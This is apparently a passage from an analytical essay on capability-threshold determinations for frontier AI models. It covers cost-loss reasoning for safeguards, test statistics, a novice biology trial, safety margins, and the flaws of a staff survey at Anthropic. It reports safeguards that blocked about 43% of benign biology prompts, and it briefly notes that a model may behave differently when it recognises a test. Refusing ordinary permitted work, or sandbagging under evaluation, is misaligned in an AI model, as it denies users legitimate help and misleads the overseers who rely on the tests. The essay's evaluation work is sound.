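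Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on November 9, and Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of a new team exercise with two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. A team of phage experts wrote the highest-rated report, but no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and at computation, but poor at judging what was new or which technical details mattered.

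Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably did not cross the threshold, but he objects that Anthropic had not said what score would have led it to conclude otherwise: "We need clarity on what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold." He describes such assessments as gathering a lot of data and then going by feel, and doubts that this will catch a sudden jump in advance.

Mythos 5.2 saved almost 80% more working days than a model released seven weeks earlier, but even the best plans still rated poorly for feasibility. Anthropic may well be right to give feasibility more weight. However, it did not say beforehand that it would, or what score (a 6, for instance) would trigger CB-2, so readers have to wonder whether it chose the measure after seeing the results.

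Nobody knows which feasibility score corresponds to CB-2, and a badly chosen number could raise a false alarm or give false reassurance. Anthropic sets cutoff scores in advance for its automated tests. Mythos 5.1 exceeded cutoffs on both tests relevant to CB-2, but Anthropic still concluded "below" because it had never regarded those tests as sufficient. It has set no cutoff for the human evidence, on which the conclusion now depends. Anthropic could avoid most of this problem by setting a provisional cutoff for that evidence and committing to explain itself in writing if a model exceeds it.

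### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have a simple rule, the cost-loss model, for acting under this kind of uncertainty. A fruit grower who hears that frost is possible can pay to heat the orchard overnight. The heating costs the same whether or not frost comes, and frost destroys the crop if the orchard is unheated.

For a capability threshold, let *p* be the probability that the model is above it, *C* the cost of the safeguards, and *L* the loss that the safeguards would prevent if the model is above. Applying them costs *C* for certain. Leaving them off costs *L* with probability *p*, so the expected loss is *pL*. The safeguards are worth applying when

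*pL* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*L*.

If *C* is 1 and *L* is 50, the cut-off is 1/50, or 2%. A developer could be 97% sure that its model is below the threshold and still be right to apply the safeguards, because the remaining 3% is above the cut-off. Anthropic therefore did not contradict itself when it placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 and restricted it anyway.

*L* is much smaller than the damage from a pandemic, because a model above the threshold does harm only if somebody misuses it and succeeds. *L* also depends on whose losses the developer counts. A company acting only in its own interests that bears the full cost of the safeguards but only a tenth of the loss would set *L* at 5 and wait until the probability reached 20%.

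Safeguards can also block harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because so many had affected harmless work, though it still barred dual-use fields such as virology. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, regularly tests a range of models on 542 biology prompts. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found that the share of benign prompts one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November, which still left about 43% unanswered.

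### Safeguards that only partly work

The rule so far assumes that safeguards prevent the whole loss. Anthropic did not expect that of its first ASL-3 protections, which it said would "almost certainly not be perfect". The Next Web reported that for most of the following year, Anthropic's bioweapon filters were not running on the contractor platforms. Safeguards can also change after launch, and SecureBio has found that the same model may respond differently to the same prompts on different days.

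If safeguards prevent only a fraction *e* of the loss, they save *epL*, and the cut-off becomes *C*/(*eL*). Safeguards that are 50% effective justify their cost only if the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is above 4%, and those that are 10% effective only if it is above 20%. Safeguards that are less than 2% effective would not be worth applying even to a model that had certainly crossed.

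It would be odd to conclude that a developer with poor safeguards may relax. Poor safeguards leave more of the loss in place, which strengthens the case for not releasing the model. Suppose that holding it back costs 6, mostly in benefits forgone, and prevents the whole loss. The three assessors from the earlier example, who saw the same negative test and arrived at 3%, 12% and 36%, would now each choose differently:

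| Probability of a crossing | Expected cost with no safeguards | With half-effective safeguards | With no release | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.5 | 1.75 | 6 | Release without safeguards |
| 12% | 6 | 4 | 6 | Release with safeguards |
| 36% | 18 | 10 | 6 | Hold the model back |

With perfect safeguards, all three would have applied them and released the model, because 3%, 12% and 36% are all above the 2% cut-off.

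Another simplification is that the rule counts no loss from a model below the threshold. Such a model still gives smaller amounts of help, and if the safeguards would prevent a loss of just 1 from that help, they would be worth using whatever the probability that the model has crossed the threshold.

### Whether a precaution makes the probability unnecessary

Some of this arithmetic favours developers who act without stating a probability. If the safeguards are cheap and work well, a developer will apply them whether the probability is 5% or 50%, so time spent arguing over the figure would be better spent improving them. A number based on weak knowledge might also mislead people into thinking someone had measured it. Anthropic leans this way in the Mythos 5.1 system card, writing that where a model surpasses a threshold but the necessary mitigations are in place, the company "may spend less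 time discussing" whether the model has crossed.

The argument works for switching on safeguards that a developer has already built, but not for deciding whether to release the model. With imperfect safeguards, the remaining loss is proportional to the probability that the model has the capability. In the table, half-effective safeguards are the right choice only when that probability is between 4% and 20%. A reader cannot tell from "treated as having CB-1 capabilities" whether the developer's estimate is in that range. Anthropic took the same kind of precaution with Opus 4 in 2025 and with much stronger models in 2026, although the probability is presumably higher for the later models.

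Other people also need the estimate. A government deciding whether to prepare for attacks, or a company about to release a similar model with weaker safeguards, faces its own costs and losses and can learn little about the danger from Anthropic's decision to be careful. Stating a probability also lets others check later whether the developer was well calibrated.

A range such as "between 5% and 20%" would have been enough to choose a row of the table, without a figure as precise as 11.4%. Even a calibrated word such as "unlikely" would be more informative than "conservatively treated". Developers most need to state a probability when they want to loosen a precaution. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the protections from Opus 4 if the model proved to be below the threshold, but it didn't say how probable that had to be to count as proved. When it cut Fable 5's biology blocks in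 August 2026, it explained that they burdened harmless users. That justifies looking for a less burdensome safeguard, but whether the new safeguard is sufficient depends on how likely it is that the model has crossed the threshold.

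## What test results can bound, and for how long

Developers mostly start from tests when they estimate a range such as "between 5% and 20%". Testers can use statistics to determine how often a model would succeed if they kept repeating the same test. It is much harder to judge from that success rate whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, and the answer goes out of date as models and methods improve.

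### No successes in 20 attempts

Say a tester gives a model 20 independent attempts at a task and it fails every time. Its true success rate may be zero, but it could also be 5%, because a model with that rate has about a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a run of 20 failures would have only a 5% chance. If the success rate is *p*, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − *p*)²⁰, so the bound solves

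(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9%.

More attempts lower the bound, but slowly. After *n* attempts with no successes, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, so a tester needs about 60 straight failures to lower it to 5% and about 300 to lower it to 1%.

Whether 14% is reassuring depends on how many times an attacker can try. At a success rate of 1%, someone who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters for hacking, where a program can often try again within seconds and see at once whether the attack worked, whereas one attempt in a laboratory may take weeks.

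The attempts also have to be independent. If a misconfigured tool makes the task impossible, all 20 attempts fail for the same reason and the tester learns nothing about the model. If all 20 were attempts at a single task, the bound applies only to that task. To bound the average success rate over a larger set of tasks, the tester has to draw tasks from that set at random. Even then, the 14% bound applies only to the model tested with those prompts and tools, while a capability threshold concerns what people could do with the model using any prompts and tools they can find.

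### What the error bar leaves out

Incomplete capability elicitation can affect a test result far more than chance does. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example from cybersecurity in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Another team gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the tools and instructions around it, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. If the 5% had come from 100 independent attempts, its 95% interval would have run from about 2% to 11%, which would have been correct for the first set-up but useless as a limit on what the model could do.

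Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish lower bounds on a capability but never upper bounds, because a model that fails a test might pass it with the next set of tools. They allow that tests could in principle work for misuse, because the tester then needs to find only what attackers could get out of the model. Developers have some advantages over attackers, such as access to versions without safety training, but they lose these advantages if somebody steals the model's weights.

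Attackers may also have more time than evaluators. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, had ten business days of access when it assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. It ran a few tests itself and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. People who use a model after its release can keep improving their methods for as long as it is available.

For AI research, Google has a reasonable answer to this problem. It does not expect other groups to put significantly more effort into machine-learning research than it does, so it can look at how much its models speed up its own work. Developers can't use this approach for biological weapons, because other groups could put significantly more effort into those than they do.

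Another problem is that tests can become saturated, or too easy for the newest models. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 were eight hours or longer. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released soon afterwards, at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval is so wide because the tests were nearly saturated, with too few long tasks to show where the model would start to fail.

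When a model saturates a test scored as a percentage, a narrow confidence interval can make its capability seem more precisely measured than it is. A model that gets 98 questions right out of 100 has a 95% interval from about 93% to just under 100%, but a far stronger model would get much the same score. By February most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had saturated, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, so the company relied on other evidence, including a survey of its staff.

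The tasks may also be unrepresentative. METR's are largely software tasks, and real work is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, which estimates horizons from scores on other benchmarks. But even a much smaller gap would matter to a developer that uses such tests to judge whether AI can replace its researchers. A narrow test can also understate the danger, because it may miss an easier route to the same harm.

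Evaluators can choose better tasks by looking for steps that attackers can't avoid. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier model developers, describes "bottleneck assessments" in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). These test for abilities that experts think would remove an obstacle to severe harm. If novices can't make a weapon without laboratory skills, and a model can't help them with laboratory work, its knowledge of virology matters much less. This argument fails if the experts are wrong about the obstacle, for example because novices could pay a company to do the laboratory work.

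Finally, a model that recognises a test may perform differently than it would in real use, and no error bar allows for that.

### The trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the obstacle of laboratory work directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers running. The trial lasted eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

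The participants worked on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but no protocols and no teaching beyond safety and a four-hour course on using AI. They had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers who assessed the samples did not know which group each had come from. Before the trial began, the team registered its main outcome, which was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

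Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The difference was not statistically significant, which means that results like these would be unsurprising if AI had no effect, but they would also be unsurprising if it had a fairly large one. At the top of the interval, AI multiplies the success rate by 2.62, which would raise it from 6.6% to about 17%, or 106 extra successes per 1,000 novices. In the earlier example about the word "significantly", one assessor set the threshold at 10 extra successes per 1,000 people and another at 50. The main result cannot rule out significant help under either definition.

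The interval is so wide because only nine people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%, but the work turned out to be much harder. Given the 6.6% success rate they saw without AI, Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12%.

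A trial with a 36% chance of detecting an effect has a 64% chance of missing it. Suppose someone began with a 20% probability that AI doubles the odds and an 80% probability that it does nothing. On hearing only that there was "no significant difference", they should lower the 20% to about 14%. The exact counts would lower it further, to about 10%, because the group with AI did slightly worse.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger and statistically significant. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, but these results are not independent, because people who are ahead at one step tend to be ahead at the next.

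Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at about 86%. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they registered beforehand. Still, it is the best available evidence that the models of mid-2025 gave novices a modest benefit in the laboratory and probably did not triple their success.

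This bound holds only for the novices and models in the trial. Claude Opus 4, which was available to participants, had raised scores by a factor of 2.53 in Anthropic's written planning exercise. The two ratios measure different things, but the contrast supports Hong and colleagues' view that written tests can overstate practical help. Participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A small group determined to make a weapon might practise more. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

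### Early-warning tests and safety margins

If a test cannot show exactly how far a model is from a threshold, a developer can leave a margin by setting an early-warning test to trigger sooner. The margin has to cover all the progress that might happen before the next assessment and while the developer puts safeguards in place. If those two periods total *t* months and an ability doubles every *d* months, the margin must be a factor of at least 2^(*t*/*d*).

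METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, in six months. If a threshold were set at a time horizon of 100 hours, a developer that tests every six months would need an alarm at about 32 hours. If it also needed two months to prepare its safeguards, the alarm should be at about 21 hours.

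The margin is sensitive to the assumed pace. Cotra notes that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. A developer that still assumed one doubling every seven months would set its alarm at about 55 hours. Its best model could score just below the alarm, and at the current pace a successor would cross the threshold about three months later, halfway to the next test.

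Google's framework provides for this by allowing the company to test more often, or adjust its alert thresholds, if the rate of progress suggests that the margin is no longer adequate. Google may also update an alert threshold after a model has triggered it, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the Critical level. This can be sensible, since an alert that harmless models keep triggering is not much use. But the alert exists partly in case the developer's judgement is wrong, and the developer uses that same judgement to decide whether to move the threshold. Publishing the old and new levels together would let outsiders see how often thresholds are moved.

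The trend seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If that also holds for the 3.6-month doubling time, horizons grow by a factor of 2.9 to 3.6 in six months. The horizons themselves are much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast models are approaching a 100-hour threshold than of how far away they are. The reanalysis could not test for one possible bias in the doubling time, which would arise if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people.

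Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The irregularity lies between 2 and 30 minutes, well below the best models' current time horizons, so it matters less for current margins.

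A more serious limit is that METR's doubling time may not apply to every subject. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and cautioned that progress on harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up in the same way. The doubling time is therefore a fair guide for the AI research threshold but a poor one for biology. Nobody knows how much a model with a high score on a virology test would still have to improve before it could replace a world-leading specialist.

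A margin also helps only if the ability used as a warning sign appears before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the two could appear at the same time, for instance because one improvement in training produced both, in which case even perfectly timed tests would give no advance warning.

### How a determination ages

Anthropic's August Risk Report came out on August 14 and covered the period to July 15. Mowshowitz said that a one-month gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now "seems like quite a while". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on November 5, 113 days after the covered period ended, which is slightly more than one doubling time.

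METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, concerns the pace of the company's research.) By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and Mythos 5.2 followed four days later. METR's careful second review of the older models therefore did not establish whether the newest ones were below the threshold.

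The 3.6-month doubling time doesn't apply to every determination, though, because it describes progress across successive new models, not improvement in an existing one. A developer's claim that none of its models has crossed a threshold goes out of date as fast as the developer builds new ones. A claim about Opus 4.6 alone goes out of date more slowly, as people find better ways to use that model. These gains can still be large, as GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 71% shows, but they don't follow a known schedule.

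Time can also strengthen a claim. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on that basis alone. By then, however, the model had been in public use for about three months. METR was persuaded that Anthropic's conclusion was right by its own tests since the release and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field.

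The novice trial's results have become outdated in a more usual way. The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared the following February. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, which was one of the main things that held the AI group back. Hong and colleagues mention a newer, specialised biology system that makes far fewer such errors, and people are becoming more skilled at using AI. They conclude that biosecurity policy "cannot be a static determination based on current models".

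### Whether determinations should expire

A developer could put an expiry date on each determination. After that date, the model's status would revert to "not shown to be below" the threshold until the developer reassessed it. Until that reassessment, the developer would apply the safeguards as a precaution or explain why it had not.

A developer that can state its margin can calculate when its claim expires. If its best model is below a threshold by a factor of *m*, the claim that it has no model above the threshold holds for about *d* × log₂ *m* months, where *d* is the doubling time in months. At the current doubling time, a claim with a factor-of-two margin lasts 3.6 months. Anthropic's three-to-six-month schedule for Risk Reports would be safe on this measure only if its models started below the threshold by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2. Where a developer can't state a margin, as in biology,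 any expiry date would be a convention, but readers would still know when to stop relying on the claim.

Expiry dates could do some harm. Developers might renew determinations by copying the old text under a new date, and readers might trust a claim until its last day even if someone had already found a much better way to use the model. A short validity period could also discourage the best studies. The novice trial took eight weeks to run and another six months to reach publication, so under a 3.6-month limit a developer might run only quick tests, which are the ones models have saturated.

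The last problem is easy to solve by letting the determination expire but not the evidence. A developer could keep citing the 2025 trial indefinitely, provided it explained in each new determination how much it had allowed for better models and more practised users.

Instead of setting a date, a developer can list events that require a reassessment. Google does roughly this for later versions of a released model, repeating the full assessment if a version has meaningful new abilities that could undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. This avoids pointless renewals, but somebody has to notice the event, and a series of small improvements may never trigger a review. It seems best to use both a date and a list of events, and reassess at whichever comes first. The date should be a few months away for a claim about all of a developer's current models, and can be later for a single older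 model that few people are still trying to improve. If a developer has withdrawn a model and kept its weights secure, the determination hardly needs a date.

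## Staff surveys and expert judgement as evidence

When a model has saturated a developer's tests, the developer can still ask the people who use the model every day what it can do. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Chris Painter of METR, who wrote that evaluators were having to choose between slow, expensive trials and "quick surveys of researchers", and called the surveys "finger-to-the-wind". Anthropic relied on such a survey in February 2026, and METR's review of it shows in unusual detail what can go wrong.

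### The survey on Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the company's threshold for AI research was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff to decide whether the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools.

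Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not said "unlikely". It had some reason to follow up, because several of them had given inconsistent answers, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and it summarized the result as 0 of 16. In the Risk Report later that month, Anthropic wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

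METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) showed that this sentence was wrong. One of the five did not directly answer the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may be true, but METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

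Mowshowitz wondered whether the follow-ups had in effect reminded people how important it was not to say yes. METR read only summaries of the conversations, but found no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure. A bigger problem is that Anthropic followed up only with the people who said yes, which could lower the number of yeses but not raise it. Some of the other eleven may have had a harder threshold in mind, or might have become more optimistic on reflection, but Anthropic does not report asking them.

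The difference between five yeses and none matters a great deal. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that each respondent has a 60% chance of saying yes if the model is above the threshold, and a 15% chance of saying yes by mistake if it is below. Each yes is then four times as likely if the model is above, and each no is 0.85/0.4 = 2.125 times as likely if it is below. If the answers are independent, the evidence in favour of "below" is

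- with no yeses: 2.125¹⁶ ≈ 170,000 to 1
- with five yeses: 2.125¹¹ / 4⁵ ≈ 4 to 1.

An assessor who initially saw a 20% chance that a model had crossed the threshold should lower that estimate to about 6% after hearing the first answers, but to almost zero after hearing "0 of 16".

Anthropic acknowledged that its argument for ruling out the threshold was "more tenuous than for any previous model", and it wrote the sabotage risk report that crossing it would have required. METR still agreed with the conclusion, but based on outside evidence.

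### What 16 answers can support

METR's main criticism of the survey concerned its answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 45%. All 16 respondents chose that answer, but this shows only that each of them put the probability below 50%. In the earlier cost-loss example, safeguards were worth applying above a probability of 2%, and this survey could not have shown whether staff put the probability above or below that.

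If the 16 respondents were a random sample of Anthropic's staff, "0 of 16" would give a 95% upper bound of about 17% on the share of staff who would say yes. The calculation is the same as for 16 failed attempts at a task, but this bound doesn't show whether the staff are right.

Their errors are also likely to be related. The 16 people work for the same company, use similar tools and presumably talk to each other about the model. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of ρ, then *n* opinions carry about as much information as

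*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.2, 16 opinions are worth 4, and 1,000 opinions are worth just under 5. METR recommends a larger sample, which would cover more kinds of work, but it would do little about mistakes that most of the staff share.

One possible source of shared error was the questionnaire. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff in the first line that it was a main input on "ruling out or in" the threshold. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thinks this framing may have nudged people towards lower answers. Everyone read the same words, so averaging their answers would not remove the effect.

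The question also required staff to predict how much better tools would help, which is hard for people who haven't tried them. An experimental scaffold had more than doubled Opus 4.6's performance on a test of speeding up low-level code, and Mowshowitz hoped that everyone surveyed knew this. METR was especially sceptical that people could judge the upper limits of a model they had not used much.

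Even regular users can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a randomized trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but that doesn't show that people have become better at estimating their effect. Anthropic's 16 respondents estimated their own productivity gains from Opus 4.6 at between 30% and 700%. Some jobs benefit more than others, but a range that wide suggests that the respondents were also measuring different things.

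Surveys are still worth improving. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that accurately capturing the views of AI companies' staff is one of the best current ways to measure how much AI speeds up their work. It criticizes Anthropic for seeming to claim a fourfold productivity gain without making clear to the public what the figure meant.

Even a better survey would have left a gap in Anthropic's argument about catastrophic risk. METR pointed out that AI could speed up research enormously without replacing every researcher, for instance if it ran and analysed all the experiments while humans chose the direction. METR also wanted an explicit argument that dangerous automation would show up in AI research before fields such as biology.

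### When a minority says yes

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had criticised the survey for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's cutoff then required only that a majority of respondents think the model could not automate a junior researcher's job and that a majority put the productivity gain below threefold. Greenblatt argued that if even a quarter of the staff thought the model could do the job, that would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that it could.

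Five of the 16 respondents initially said that Opus 4.6 could already do the job or was likely to be able to within three months. If "likely" means at least 50% and "already possible" means close to 100%, the 16 first answers average at least 22%, even if the other eleven people were certain that the model would fall short.

A simple average may give the five too much weight if, as Anthropic believes, they misunderstood the question. But there is also a case for giving them more weight than the rest, because people who have not found a good way to use a model may have seen only the effects of poor prompts. However, heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, which is why Anthropic included staff from infrastructure and general research. Two people could therefore disagree and both be right about their own work. Anthropic would have helped readers by saying what kinds of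 work the five did.

In April, Anthropic surveyed 18 staff about a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months of work on the scaffolding. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, but this time it left the answers as they were. It described the results as consistent with the model not being a replacement. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos the System Card*, replied that the question should be whether the results are inconsistent with the model being a replacement, and he thought they were not.

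By then the survey was no longer the main evidence. Anthropic placed Mythos Preview below the threshold mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, based on conversations with employees and observation of their work. It published examples of the model's mistakes, but conceded that it was "inherently difficult" to make the basis for this judgement clear to others. The officer may well have been right, but an overall impression gives a reviewer much less to check than a survey does. METR could find the faults in the February survey because it had a questionnaire and answers to examine.

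### How structured elicitation works

Other fields have procedures for obtaining probabilities from people who know a subject, known as expert elicitation. Researchers have used them for nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and a volcanic eruption on Montserrat that lasted for years. A typical exercise has four steps:

1. The organisers write neutral questions that pass the clarity test, and try them out on people who will not take part.
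2. Each expert answers alone, usually with three numbers for each unknown quantity. The expert should think that the truth has a 5% chance of being below the first number, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third.
3. The experts may then compare their reasons and privately revise their answers. The organisers keep both sets. If discussion came first, a confident or senior colleague could pull everyone towards one view before anybody had written down another.
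4. The organisers combine the answers into a single distribution, and publish the individual answers with it.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, added a way of testing the experts. In his method, also called the Classical Model, the experts also answer questions from their own field whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn. There are usually about ten of these questions (Cooke and Colson, 2015, *Progress with Out of Sample Validation*). Each expert receives a calibration score and an information score, which together determine the expert's weight in the final answer (Hanea and Nane, *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*).

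The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. For example, if an expert gives 90% ranges for ten quantities, about nine of the true values should fall inside them. An expert who misses once, with the other nine values split about evenly around the middle estimates, scores about 0.68. One who misses five times, twice on one side and three times on the other, scores about 0.014. If their ranges are equally narrow, the second expert gets about a fiftieth of the first one's weight. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, because an expert could otherwise capture every true value by giving very wide ones. It affects the weight less than calibration does, so narrow ranges cannot make up for poor calibration.

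The organisers also have to average the experts' whole distributions, not just the endpoints. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which neither of them believes. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. Their middle estimates averaged 533, but the true number was 200. The middle of their combined distribution was close to 200, with or without performance weights.

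### How well it performs

There is good reason to test experts. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke looked at 33 applications of the method and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate when answering questions about their own subjects.

Cooke and colleagues later compiled 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 questions whose answers became known. Averaging the experts' best guesses, the usual shortcut, typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as combining their full distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as weighting those distributions by the experts' performance. So asking for ranges helps even if nobody scores the experts.

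Researchers tested the weights by setting them with about 80% of the questions and checking them on the rest. Weighting experts by their performance beat weighting them equally in 42 of the 49 studies. The researchers also shuffled answers among the members of each panel and found that luck could not explain why some experts did better than others.

Most of the gain from performance weights came from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, performance weights averaged a calibration score of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. This small loss is usually worth accepting for a more precise answer, but a developer that is mainly worried about missing a dangerous model may prefer the wider ranges, and could reasonably publish both sets.

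All these results concern questions whose answers became known. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* notes that true out-of-sample validation is "rarely possible" in such studies, because nobody learns the answers to the questions of interest soon enough. For instance, the study behind *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment* used the method to estimate whether two invasive fish species would establish themselves in Lake Erie. Performance weights again did better than equal weights, but the researchers tested them on other questions about the experts' field, not on the invasion itself.

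Capability thresholds have the same problem. An expert who correctly predicts a model's score on next month's virology test may still have no idea whether the model could replace a world-leading specialist. If all the experts wrongly assume, for example, that laboratory skill will remain an obstacle, weighting their judgements differently won't correct the error. Elicitation can show what a group believes and how good its members are at related questions, but it can't give them the experience they lack.

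The method works better for the AI research threshold than for biology, because a developer can ask test questions that are close to the real question and learn the answers quickly. Staff could predict how many of the model's next 200 code changes reviewers will accept without edits, or how much another team's nearly finished scaffold will raise a test score.

### Rewriting the survey question

Anthropic's question left staff to decide which work counted, how much help the model could have and how good a replacement had to be. A version that comes closer to passing the clarity test might read:

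> Anthropic randomly picks 20 projects that entry-level researchers completed last quarter and that took at least a week. Opus 4.6 attempts all of them, with tools that three engineers could build in three months and no more help than a new researcher would get. Managers compare each attempt with the original without knowing who did either. On how many of the 20 projects will the model's work be at least as good as the original?

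Each respondent would give the three numbers described above, and then the probability that the answer is at least 18, the cutoff Anthropic would have chosen beforehand to represent the threshold. Everyone would then be forecasting the same thing. The question would make sense even if Anthropic did not run all 20 projects, although running even a few would help show whose forecasts were good.

The rest of the survey would change too:

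| | February 2026 survey | Redesigned survey |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" | "Survey on Opus 4.6's research work" |
| Lowest possible answer | "Unlikely", meaning below 50% | Any percentage, including 0.1% |
| Follow-up | Individual conversations with the five who did not say "unlikely" | One discussion for all 16, then a second private answer |
| Experience with the model | Little detail | Hours spent with the final version and with the best scaffold |
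| Test of the respondents | None | Ten questions with answers due within a month |
| Rule for the result | None set in advance | A combined probability of 5% or more means "not shown to be below" |

METR proposed some of these changes itself, including neutral wording, more detail about access to the model, and either a "<1%" option or a free choice of percentage.

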